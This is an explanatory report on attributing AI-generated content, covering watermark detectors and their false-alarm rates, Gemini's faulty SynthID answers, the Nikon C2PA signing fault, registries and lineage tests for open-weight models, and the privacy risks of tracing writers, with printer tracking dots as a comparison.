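Checking a text for many companies' marks makes a false match more likely. According to GeekWire, 82 of the organisations that signed the EU's Code of Practice signed its section on marking. If each of the 82 ran its own detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and their errors were independent, an unmarked text would have a 0.999^82 chance, or about 92%, of triggering none of them. The other 8% of unmarked texts, or about 79,000 in a million, would get at least one false match.

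To bring the combined false-positive rate back to 0.1%, each detector could flag only about one unmarked text in 82,000. If the detectors average word scores, as in the simplified watermark test described earlier, they would need about 50% more text to still find 95% of marked texts. If they tended to wrongly flag the same texts, fewer writers would be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged by several detectors at once, which could look like confirmation.

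Few operators publish the figures needed for such calculations. In August 2026, GeekWire noted that Anthropic had not given a false-alarm rate for its text watermark. On 6 October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone who signs in can test pictures, video and sound for SynthID. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no accuracy rates in the site's documentation. Google says that people make a million verification requests a day across its products. If half of those requests involved unmarked files, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 500 false alarms a day.

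### Disputed results from Gemini

A detector can also be right while the software that reports its result is wrong. Google lets people check for SynthID by asking its Gemini chatbot, and in July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories noticed that Gemini contradicted itself about a video. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes the staff's subsequent tests of real and AI-generated pictures and videos in four chats. In every chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first file when they asked about the second. Gemini therefore reported a real photograph as marked if someone had uploaded an AI picture first. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

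In an earlier dispute that remains unexplained, Gemini gave three different answers about the origin of one picture. The White House posted the picture, which shows the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, in January 2026. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) recounts that the news site's reporters asked Gemini to check it for SynthID. Gemini's first response was that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture, and the site published a story on that basis. When the reporters repeated the test at Google's request, Gemini classified the picture as an authentic photograph. In a third test, the response was that SynthID showed no sign of Google's AI.

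Google could not reproduce the first answer and did not explain why the answers differed. The fault that Schenk found doesn't fit this case well, because Gemini's first answer distinguished the White House picture from an unaltered one. Without another way to test for the mark, the reporters could not tell whether the first answer had reported a mark that wasn't there or the third had missed a real one.

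There was good evidence that someone had altered the picture. Less than an hour earlier, the Homeland Security Secretary had posted a version in which Levy Armstrong was not crying. Her lawyer said she had not cried, and the White House did not dispute the alteration. But none of this showed whose software had made the change, so the attribution to Google rested entirely on the first test.

Photographers can sometimes use their own records to dispute a false match. In a report to Google, a photographer (Tellerrandstories, 2026) says Gemini wrongly linked a picture to SynthID. The photographer cites the camera's RAW file, which holds unprocessed sensor data, and a list of ordinary Adobe Lightroom adjustments. This is one side's account, but an outsider could compare the RAW file with the finished picture. Someone who took the photograph on a phone and kept only a compressed copy would have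 less evidence.

### Genuine marks on other people's work

A genuine watermark can still mislead people about who made the content. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, found a SynthID watermark on a manipulated image from the shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. The image resembled real footage, and PolitiFact thought someone might have made it by asking an AI tool to "enhance" a screenshot. It would have been wrong to conclude from the watermark that the scene was invented, but the details were still unreliable because AI tools often distort what they enhance.

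Text that Claude has translated or condensed also carries a genuine watermark, even if the ideas are the writer's own. The writer's best defence is the original draft and the request to Claude. Writers may need to keep both for a long time, since a watermark does not expire. GeekWire describes a hypothetical student whose first-year essay isn't tested because nobody at her university has a detector, but who is questioned about it two years later.

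Anthropic also warns that people may change marked content, excerpt it or combine it with other material. If the magazine's editor mistyped the storage temperature, the app's stored copy of Claude's answer would show the temperature the model gave.

For files that are only partly generated, Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a display that highlights the parts most likely to carry the watermark.

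### Forged marks and closed detectors

Researchers have forged the watermarks of some published schemes, so that text from other sources tested as marked. The damage falls mainly on the provider's reputation, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025). If someone forged Claude's watermark on an article telling people with diabetes to skip their insulin, Anthropic would have to convince the public that Claude had not written it.

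Providers protect a text watermark mainly by keeping its key secret. The same key adds and detects the mark, so if Anthropic published its key to let people check for Claude's text, anyone could also produce text with Claude's mark. A digital signature avoids this problem because its public key can only check signatures. This helps explain why Anthropic offers its file checker to the public but limits its text detector to approved organisations.

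Hiding a signature inside a watermark would let anyone check the watermark safely, but a common modern signature takes 512 bits, far more than the text and picture watermarks described earlier can carry. Public verification therefore works best for signed metadata, which is lost much more easily than a watermark.

A provider could keep the key secret and let everyone use the detector, but unlimited testing would make the mark easier to imitate or remove. Google's public site is a compromise. According to Rijo, users must sign in, Google limits how many files they can check each day, and the terms forbid automated bulk checks.

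These limits also make the detector harder to audit. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, an outsider would have to test about 3,000 unmarked files without a false alarm. This could take a long time under a daily limit.

The public also cannot find faults in closed detectors, because it cannot use them. Lead Stories discovered Gemini's mistake because any user could repeat the test. If a detector open only to approved organisations had the same fault, an accused writer might see only the result. A provider that keeps its detector closed should at least let independent auditors run large tests and publish the error rates.

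Some defences make the mark harder to forge. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes that the provider choose at random among several secret keys for each request. This made known forgery methods succeed much less often. However, the detector must test every key and apply a stricter threshold to each to keep its overall false-alarm rate the same. With four keys, a simplified detector would need about 17% more text to find the same share of marked passages.

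Another approach ties the mark to the meaning of the text. Ideally, the mark would survive a paraphrase but not a change that reversed the advice. This is difficult because a small change in wording can greatly change the meaning. If someone changes "8 degrees" to "18 degrees" in the insulin article, the software has to treat that one extra digit as more important than a rewritten introduction. A mark that disappeared after any edit would avoid this difficulty, but even correcting a comma would remove it.

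An earlier defence makes the mark disappear when someone alters a marked text, so the text is treated as unmarked. *DualGuard* (2025) argues that this clears the provider but does not help anyone find out what happened. The paper's own method aims to detect the tampering and trace its source.

### The Nikon camera case

Signing systems have issued valid credentials for content that did not merit them. The best-documented case involves Nikon's Z6III camera. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let the camera sign photographs using the C2PA standard. Nikon said the service was mainly for media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trust.

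Eight days later, on 4 September, Nikon confirmed a fault and soon suspended the service. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found that the Z6 III would sign a picture taken with another camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The camera signed the picture itself, so Horshack did not have to steal a key. A checking tool that accepted the signature would have attributed an image generator's work to a Nikon camera.

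The suspension kept new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. About two weeks after confirming the fault, Nikon told users that it was revoking every certificate it had issued for the service.

The revocation also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. Nikon told them that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of origin. Independent timestamps can preserve the validity of signatures made before a key is stolen, but they could not have helped here because the software had been faulty since the service began.

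Even after Nikon revoked the certificate, many checking tools still accepted Horshack's pictures. Tools that checked for revocation rejected them, but PetaPixel reports that the available tools did not do this by default. heise online's *Photo news* also noted that other checking sites still accepted the images. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one open-source tool to make the check automatic. Nikon's service was still unavailable almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

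Nikon learned of the fault because someone reported it openly, but after the DigiNotar break-in, investigators could not list all the false certificates. An AI company that could not identify all the false credentials would have to choose between leaving some in use and revoking the credentials on millions of genuine files.

### Combining evidence

A second piece of evidence can make a doubtful hit much more reliable. In the earlier example with 0.1% of texts marked, the detector flagged 1,949 texts, and about half of those hits were wrong. Suppose the publisher then runs a different kind of check that confirms 95% of the correct hits and only 1% of the false ones. About 900 correct hits and 10 false ones remain, so about 99% of the remaining hits are correct. However, the publisher misses about 50 more marked texts.

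This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. Running the same detector again would flag the same texts. A manifest and a watermark are a better pair, because the manifest depends on a signature and the watermark on the content. OpenAI has combined them in its pictures since May 2026. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell. The watermark survived after people screenshotted the image and shared it on several platforms, and it showed that the image was AI-generated.

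Camera makers can also combine evidence. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* supplements a signature with a check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject rather than a picture on a screen. A signature alone cannot show this, because the camera would also sign a photograph of a screen. As of December 2026, Sony's system covers still pictures but not video.

Writers have found that AI detectors that agree do not always provide independent evidence. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it as AI-generated. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. The client told NPR (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026) that she chose another writer for experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags.

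These detectors analyze style instead of checking for a secret mark. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that they look for habits such as frequent dashes and lists of three. Detectors that look for the same habits may all misjudge the same writer. Published work poses another problem, because text from a language model's training data is often unusually predictable to the model, and many detectors treat predictability as a sign of AI. This might explain why one detector labeled a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

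Musicians have similar complaints. In *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, Boisvert (2026) argues that tools meant to keep AI-generated music off streaming platforms are hurting the independent artists they should protect.

### What a hit can prove

The companies that run detectors caution users against concluding too much from a hit. Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive". Google says a file with a SynthID watermark was likely generated or edited by an AI model that uses SynthID, but that in very rare cases the detector can flag a file that never had the mark. It advises people to collect more than one piece of evidence before making a decision.

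Google's wording also doesn't identify which company was involved, because the site detects marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, as well as Google's own. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Content Credentials can also accompany content made without AI.

The evidence required should depend on the consequences for the accused. A single positive result from a detector is a good reason to ask a student for drafts or a provider for its records. Before punishing the student or suing the provider, an accuser should also know the detector's error rate and how common marked texts are in similar collections, and have evidence from a separate source. The accused should be able to see the result and have someone else repeat the test. Some people who used AI dishonestly will escape punishment under this standard, especially when providers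 keep no records.

Editors often have to decide with less evidence. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns that an author can lose a contract and a reputation over a false positive, and that undetected AI writing can damage readers' trust. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not use detectors to screen manuscripts, although he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". That would protect an honest writer's reputation after a false positive, but the writer would still lose the sale.

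## What can a registry do about open-weight models?

A registry can record who released an open-weight model and exactly which file they released. It can't control what happens next, because anyone can download the weights, change them and run them without the developer's marks. Tests can often show that a changed model descends from a registered one. But these tests usually compare two models, and an investigator with a suspicious text may have no model to compare.

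### Why developers can't guarantee marks

The text watermarks on Claude and Gemini come from the software that picks each word, not from the weights. People who download a model choose their own software, so they can generate text without the watermark, as Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. Whoever runs the model also decides whether to attach signed metadata or keep logs.

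Suppose the maker of the writing app stops paying for Claude and runs Curlew, a hypothetical open-weight model, on its own servers. Curlew's developer never sees the request, and the app's maker now decides whether the insulin paragraph carries a watermark and whether anyone keeps a record of it.

People who switch to open-weight models give up less quality than they once did. In 2026 the best ones were about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks, depending on the ability tested. A year-old model can easily write a paragraph about insulin or a convincing scam email.

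There are also far more open models than any existing registry handles. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). When Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) wrote *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, the site had 1.5 million models and was adding more than 100,000 a month. Fewer than 30% named a parent, the model they were derived from. Some had no parent to name, but more than half had no description.

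### One model and its descendants

Suppose Curlew's developer registers the model's name, a contact address and a hash of the weights. Four other people then download the weights and use them in different ways. The table shows one way a registry could treat the results.

| What someone does | What happens to the weights | Is it still Curlew? | Who should answer for the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
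| Compresses Curlew | They become less precise | Yes, in another format | Mainly Curlew's developer |
| Fine-tunes it on travel health advice | Some or all of them change | No, it is a child of Curlew | The fine-tuner, except for inherited faults |
| Merges it with another model | They become a blend of both models' weights | No, it has two parents | Whoever released the merged model |
| Trains a different model on its answers | The new model copies none of them | No, it is a separate model | The new model's developer |

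If any of these people offered their model to the public through an app, they would also be responsible for how the app used it.

A registry should record each fine-tuned model's parent so that investigators can trace faults. If a model fine-tuned from Curlew recommends a dangerous storage temperature for insulin, an investigator can ask the original Curlew the same question. If Curlew gives the same wrong answer, the fault probably came from Curlew, and its other descendants need checking too. If Curlew answers correctly, the fine-tuning is the more likely cause.

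*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that checking licence compliance may mean tracing a model's descendants through several generations. Descendants can also inherit weaknesses. Harmful prompts that work on a model are more likely to work on versions fine-tuned from it than prompts developed on an unrelated model.

Merging combines models, so the resulting model has more than one parent. The simplest kind averages two models' weights, so 0.40 in one and 0.60 in the other become 0.50. This takes little computation and no training. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. A registry entry would therefore need to be able to list several parents and the share each contributed. *modelDNA* describes a way to estimate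 those shares from samples of the weights, which could help when the person who merged the models doesn't state them.

### Marks inside the weights

A developer can try to build a watermark into a model's weights, so that its text carries the mark whatever software runs the model. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a small random number to each weight in one part of the model and uses the list of these numbers as the secret key. To test a text, the detector calculates how a slight increase in each of these weights would change the model's probability of writing that text. It then checks whether these effects correlate with the numbers in the key.

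Suppose the key for three weights is 1, −1 and 1, and the effects are 2, −1 and 2. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The detector divides this by the overall size of the effects, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, for a score of 1.67. Scores for text unrelated to the key follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 1 in 21 such texts would score at least this high. A real model has millions of weights to compare, and longer texts from the marked model tend to score higher.

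This gives the detector a known false-alarm rate. The tester needs the model's weights as well as the key, but Curlew's weights are public.

Another method trains the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself until it favours the marked words without the software. Gloaguen and colleagues tested both methods on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. After each change to the model, they generated 100 texts of 200 tokens and set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts.

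| Change to the model | Marked texts found, imitation method | Marked texts found, GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

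The fine-tuning rows are for training that updates every weight. Detection fell less with a popular method that uses less compute and trains only a small set of additional weights. After 2,500 steps of this training on mathematics, detection was 99% for the imitation method and 96% for GaussMark.

A detector that catches 22% of the retrained model's texts and wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts is too unreliable to attribute one paragraph. If one text in ten came from the model, only about a third of the detector's hits would be correct. But the same weak mark could identify the model behind a whole service. Among 100 articles from an app running this model, the detector would flag about 22, compared with about 5 if the articles were unmarked, and chance would almost never produce such a difference.

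Marks also fade fastest in text on the subject of the new training. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on German or mathematics, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. Detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% in the new subject and 28–40% in other subjects. A version of Curlew fine-tuned on travel health would therefore probably lose its mark first in texts like the insulin paragraph.

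Later methods last longer, but their marks still weaken. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports detecting 70% of marked texts after 300 fine-tuning steps and 37% after 1,500, compared with at most 48% and 23% for earlier methods. *OpenStamp* (2026) also outlasted GaussMark, although every mark in its tests weakened. In *MarkTune* (2025), compression to 8 bits alone cut the detection rate from 96% to 75%, and a merge cut it to 58%. These tests used different models and false-alarm rates, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods.

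Scharff and colleagues train the mark into a model in a way that makes merging less likely to remove it. At each training step they temporarily blend the model with its unmarked original, then adjust the weights so that the blend still carries the mark. For one common type of merge, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The largest model they tried had 8 billion parameters, and they tested only two or three merges in a row.

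More training on marked text helps too. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to learn the mark on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found 84% of marked texts, compared with 73% after the usual training. Doing the same with a large model would be expensive, and the developer would pay for a mark that mainly benefits other people.

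### Testing descent

A registry can also check whether one model comes from another without relying on a mark. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe a test that requires only the ability to send the models prompts. They give the suspect model and its possible parents up to 3,000 short, random prompts and compare the first token of each answer. They also compare the suspect with unrelated "control" models, since any two language models will sometimes agree.

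Suppose the travel-health model agrees with Curlew on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar control model on 250, a difference of 15 percentage points. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is about 2 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Curlew is identified as the parent only if its agreement rate is higher than every control's by a convincing margin.

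Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, the test detected 80% to 90% of the parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct. Using more prompts revealed more children but also produced more false positives, because the test began to detect similarities with other causes. For example, two unrelated medical models can agree often because they were trained on similar data.

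The choice of controls greatly affects accuracy. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the named parents were correct in one collection and under 10% in the other, which included many specialised models. Accuracy was close to 100% when the researchers already suspected one particular parent. This is encouraging for a registry, which would often need only to check a declared parent. However, the largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, and nobody was trying to hide a model's origin.

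Tests that compare weights are much more reliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model's internal units start in a random order, and fine-tuning changes the units but normally keeps that order. If two unrelated models had four units each, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that every unit in one was most like the unit in the same position in the other. Real models have thousands of units in each layer, so such a match is practically impossible by coincidence.

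Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models that share the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, and the probability of each result arising by chance was too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. McKernon and colleagues would require a new submission after a 20% increase, so a model can need a new registry entry even when its parent is still easy to identify.

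This test can miss related models if their designs differ or someone has disguised the weights. A second test handles many such cases, though without the same mathematical guarantee. It showed no sign of a problem on the 141 unrelated pairs, and it traced individual layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 models back to Llama 3.1.

Each of these tests needs the weights of both models. Hugging Face has them for the public models it hosts, but a company that runs a private version of Curlew doesn't have to share its weights with anyone.

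*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers developers another way to test such a service. Models tend to memorize text better when it appears late in training. A developer who kept the order of the training data can therefore check whether the suspect model remembers the later texts better. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the evidence was extremely strong in all but six cases. This method requires the suspect model's probabilities for the training texts, which many services don't reveal. The paper also describes versions that need only the model's text, and these come closer than any of the other tests to attributing an output. One of them requires the developer to repeat the last part of the training run with the data in a different order.

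### Mapping model families

Horwitz and colleagues propose combining such results into a map of all public models that shows which came from which and how. Their first version, built from the parent models that people had declared, covers more than 60,000 models. If Curlew's developer discovered that its training data contained private medical records, the map would show which other models had inherited the problem.

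A map of model lineage is reliable only if the links in it are accurate. *modelDNA* describes the record of which models were fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system". In September 2024, the makers of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tuned model, but other developers compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims didn't hold up.

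*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake a family test can make. If Hugging Face compared Curlew with all 2.9 million repositories, it would wrongly name about 290 models as descendants even with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. With access to weights, the site could set a far stricter threshold and still find most ordinary fine-tuned versions. If a result is based only on prompts, a public registry should ask the model's maker about it before publishing anything.

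### Models trained on another model's answers

Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". Researchers disagree about whether this makes the student a descendant. Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent, because they started from different random weights. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts a student as derived if its maker used the teacher's answers without permission.

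How a registry defines descent affects which models a test will find. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares weights and, in its benchmarks, perfectly separates fine-tuned, compressed and merged descendants from distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers. This is the right result for tracing copied weights, but it doesn't help a company find out who trained on its answers. A registry could avoid the dispute over what counts as descent by recording "weights from" and "trained on answers from" separately.

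The second field would be hard to check. *Watermark Basins* (2026) cites reports from Anthropic, Google and others that people collect models' answers on a large scale to train competing models. Developers who do this have little reason to name the model whose answers they used.

A watermark can sometimes reveal which "teacher" model's outputs were used to train a "student" model. *TextSeal* describes a test in which a small Qwen model was trained on a larger model's watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. The student learned to prefer the marked words with all three watermarks tested. The researchers measured this by feeding the student its own training texts, which an outsider would rarely have. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes a test for closed student models, which samples their next words and counts how many are on the teacher's secret "green list".

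This inheritance helps catch copying but makes attribution harder. If a student learns Curlew's mark well enough to reproduce it, a detector may attribute the student's text to Curlew. A hit would then show only that the text came from Curlew or from a model trained on its answers, and the registry entry should include this caveat.

### Who should have to register or mark?

A registry could require an entry only for the original release of a large model. McKernon and colleagues' thresholds would do this with little burden, since few developers train such models. But the thresholds exclude older models, so Llama 2 and its many descendants would need no entry.

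Lawmakers could also require developers to put marks in the weights. The EU's AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from its duty to mark generated content. Given the results for fine-tuning, a developer can reasonably promise only that Curlew carried a detectable mark at release. It would be unfair to hold the developer responsible if someone else's training removed it.

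Hosting sites are better placed to track a model's descendants. Hugging Face could require uploaders to name a model's parents and check their answers against the weights. This would take an honest uploader a few seconds and fill the largest gap in the record of which models derive from which. People could still share files elsewhere, but they would reach fewer users.

The most effective way to make outputs traceable is probably to place a duty on companies that offer a model to the public. The writing app's maker controls the software that runs Curlew, so it can add a watermark when text is generated and keep a log, as Anthropic does for Claude. China's registry already lists public services, whether or not their models are open.

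Opponents of registration can fairly object that it would burden honest developers and fail to record anyone else. If officials spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 new models a month, they would need about 100 full-time staff. A scammer could still download Curlew and run it at home without appearing in any record.

Supporters can reply that covering the most-used services would still help. If half of all texts came from AI, and services that add reliable marks produced 80% of those, only one in six of the unmarked texts would come from AI. This would help teachers and publishers with ordinary texts, but it would help police much less, because criminals would choose models that don't mark their output.

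The objection is a good reason to exempt hobbyists from reports and fees, but a weak reason to exempt public services or leave out a model's parents. Much of the harm that investigators look into is accidental, and the people involved have no reason to hide. If Curlew's developer found that the model gave a dangerous temperature for insulin, the registry would show which fine-tuned versions and public services used it. The developer could then warn the app's maker, who could use its log to find the magazine's paragraph and have it corrected.

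## What does attribution cost in privacy?

The log that would let an app maker find and correct a dangerous paragraph about insulin could also expose a writer who has good reason to stay anonymous. The risk grows as attribution becomes more precise. A provider's name applies to everyone who uses that company's models, while a unique number on each output can be traced through the provider's records to one account.

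### An anonymous leaflet

Suppose a nurse at a hospital with 3,000 staff believes that managers are hiding how often patients catch infections there. She uses a chatbot that runs on Heron, a hypothetical model, to turn her notes into a leaflet, and she leaves copies in the canteen. The managers assume that someone on the staff wrote it. The table shows how far different marks in the text might narrow their search if they could also find out who used which service and when.

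| What the mark reveals | Staff who fit |
|---|---|
| An AI wrote the leaflet | 1,500 |
| The company behind Heron | 300 |
| Heron 2.1, which only paying customers get | 40 |
| Heron 2.1, at 21:14 on 3 March | 2 |
| A number unique to this output | 1 |

The unique number doesn't contain the nurse's name, so Heron's company would have to look it up in a log to find her account, which might include an email address or a payment card. If she had used another firm's app, Heron's log would lead only to that firm, which would have to search its own records. In either case, the search would lead to an account holder, who may not be the person who typed the request.

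A watermark that can hold a model version can often hold a user's ID too. The 16-bit message described earlier could instead identify 65,536 people, and 33 bits would be enough to identify everyone alive. Text watermarks can't yet carry 33 bits reliably, but Google's image watermark can hold far more. For images, privacy therefore depends mainly on what the provider puts in the message.

Anthropic says its file credentials and text watermark contain nothing that identifies a user. If the nurse had used Claude, a hit would place her among the staff who use Claude, but the managers would also learn which company might have records.

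Unmarked writing can still reveal its author. The journalist Kelsey Piper, while logged out, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished political column, and the model identified her, according to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026). Piper has published a great deal, so someone who has published nothing would be harder to recognise. Letting a chatbot choose the words may also help hide that person's style.

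### Tracking dots in colour printers

Many colour laser printers have added a hidden mark to every page for decades. The *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, explains the mark used by one line of Xerox printers. The printer covers the page with copies of a grid of tiny yellow dots, 15 columns by 8 rows, that encodes the date, the time and the printer's serial number.

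The serial number 00654321 takes up four columns, for 00, 65, 43 and 21. Dots in a column stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 65 needs two dots, for 64 and 1. The printer adds a dot in the top row whenever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so the column for 65 has three. Anyone who counts an even number of dots in a column knows they have misread it.

The public learned of printers' tracking dots from the press. In October 2004, *PC World* reported that Dutch railway police were using printers' serial numbers to investigate a large ticket forgery. In November, it reported that several manufacturers' printers marked every colour page. EFF complained that the US Secret Service had worked on the scheme with manufacturers since at least the early 1990s without public discussion. EFF's supporters sent in test pages, and its researchers cracked the Xerox code in 2005. By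 then the Secret Service had admitted that the marks were part of a deal with selected manufacturers, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*.

Police can trace the dots to a person in much the same way as the number on the nurse's leaflet. They read the serial number, then ask the manufacturer or seller who bought the printer. A Xerox researcher told EFF that the company considered each Secret Service request separately and identified machines only for suspected counterfeit money, never for pamphlets or letters. But no law required these limits, and EFF could not rule out that the government had a copy of the whole customer database.

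Frattini told a Finnish member of the European Parliament that the European Commission knew of no specific national or European law on the dots (*Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, 2008). He added that using them to identify individuals might violate the rights to privacy and data protection.

Ten years later, researchers in Dresden examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers and found patterns nobody had described before. Most of the manufacturers they asked declined to comment, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* mentions government documents suggesting that all the major manufacturers had secretly agreed to make their printers traceable. EFF never confirmed this, but advises people to assume that every modern colour laser printer leaves some identifying mark.

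The best-known case doesn't clearly show that the dots can identify a leaker. In June 2017 the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor, on suspicion of leaking a secret National Security Agency report to The Intercept. TU Dresden repeats reports that the dots identified her. Outside experts read a printer's serial number and a time on 9 May from the pages that The Intercept published, but *How the Feds Nabbed Suspected NSA Leaker Reality Winner* (Hackett, 2017) notes that the FBI's affidavit doesn't mention the dots. An internal audit found that only six people had printed the report, and a check of their emails showed that Winner had been in touch with the news site. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code* (2017) also says that court documents pointed to computer logs.

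An anonymous writer who uses AI may have more to fear from logs than from marks in the text. If Heron's company keeps every answer, it can search for the leaflet's wording whether or not the text contains a number.

### Where personal data collects

Everyone who receives a file also receives its signed metadata. If the nurse had exported her leaflet as a PDF, its manifest might show when the text was generated, to the second. A chatbot that gives 500 million answers a day produces about 5,800 a second, so the time alone would not identify her to a reader. But the provider could search those 5,800 answers for one about hospital infections. A manifest can also store the prompt, and hers might mention the ward where she works.

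A unique number could enter the metadata without anyone intending to track people. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by WITNESS, called for an identifier that a file's watermark or content fingerprint could also refer to. If a company gave each file its own identifier, it would create the situation described in the last row of the table.

Provider logs contain much that users never publish. The nurse's log might include her first draft, with a colleague's name in it, and an earlier question about whether the law protects whistleblowers. The longer a provider keeps such records, the more outputs it can trace, and the more a thief or a dishonest employee could learn.

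Detectors collect data about the people who check content. Google's public SynthID portal deletes an uploaded file once it returns a result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours, according to Rijo. Because users must sign in, Google can connect a check to an account. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the portal also recognises other companies' marks, with Apple's to follow, so Google receives files made with its competitors' tools.

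A newsroom may need to keep secret that it has a certain picture. During the portal's test phase, Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* collected each journalist's name, publisher and a work email linked to a Google account. Signed metadata is easier to check in private. Anthropic says any tool that supports C2PA can read its file credentials, so a journalist with suitable software could inspect a leaked file on her own computer, which she couldn't do with a watermark that needs a secret key.

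Even a registry lookup can reveal which AI company a user is contacting and roughly when. In the register that Flores proposes, the user's software first looks up the company's record in the domain name system, the internet's address book. Whoever runs that lookup service, or watches the connection to it, can see the request. If the nurse wrote her leaflet on the hospital's network, the network's managers might see that a computer on her ward had looked up Heron at 21:14.

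### The case against tracing people, and the case for it

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, objected that the second draft of the EU Code had no privacy safeguards for signed metadata, although it had some for other kinds of marking. The drafters seemed to rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. WITNESS considers that inadequate because people disagree about which metadata counts as personal data, so each company would decide differently. It also expects other countries to copy the Code, including many that have no equivalent of the GDPR.

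The draft Code also required companies to preserve existing metadata. WITNESS pointed out that a company would break the Code by deleting the name of someone who had never agreed to appear in a file, even if deletion was the only way to protect that person. It asked for an exception limited to personal information.

EFF lawyer Lee Tien made a broader objection to the printer dots. He compared the people at risk to the dissidents who circulated banned writing in the Soviet Union, and said such movements would always need the anonymity of paper. FindLaw's *Printers and Privacy* calls laser printers the modern form of the printing press. Chatbots may deserve a similar comparison, since they help people who write poorly or in a second language produce a persuasive leaflet.

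Investigators also have a strong case. In 2005 a Secret Service spokesman said that copiers and printers produced 56% of counterfeit currency, up from 1% ten years earlier, according to the news column *Privacy worries?*. A serial number can show that forged notes found in several cities came from one machine.

Victims often need to know who requested an output, too. If someone uses a chatbot to write threats to a former partner, identifying the model hardly helps her. The provider's log may be the only record of who asked for the threats. A log can also clear a suspect by showing that someone else's account requested the text.

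Some disputes can be settled with much less identifying information. In 2025, collectors used printer tracking dots to show that supposed Pokémon card prototypes from the mid-1990s had been printed in 2024. The date exposed the cards as fakes, so nobody had to know who owned the printer.

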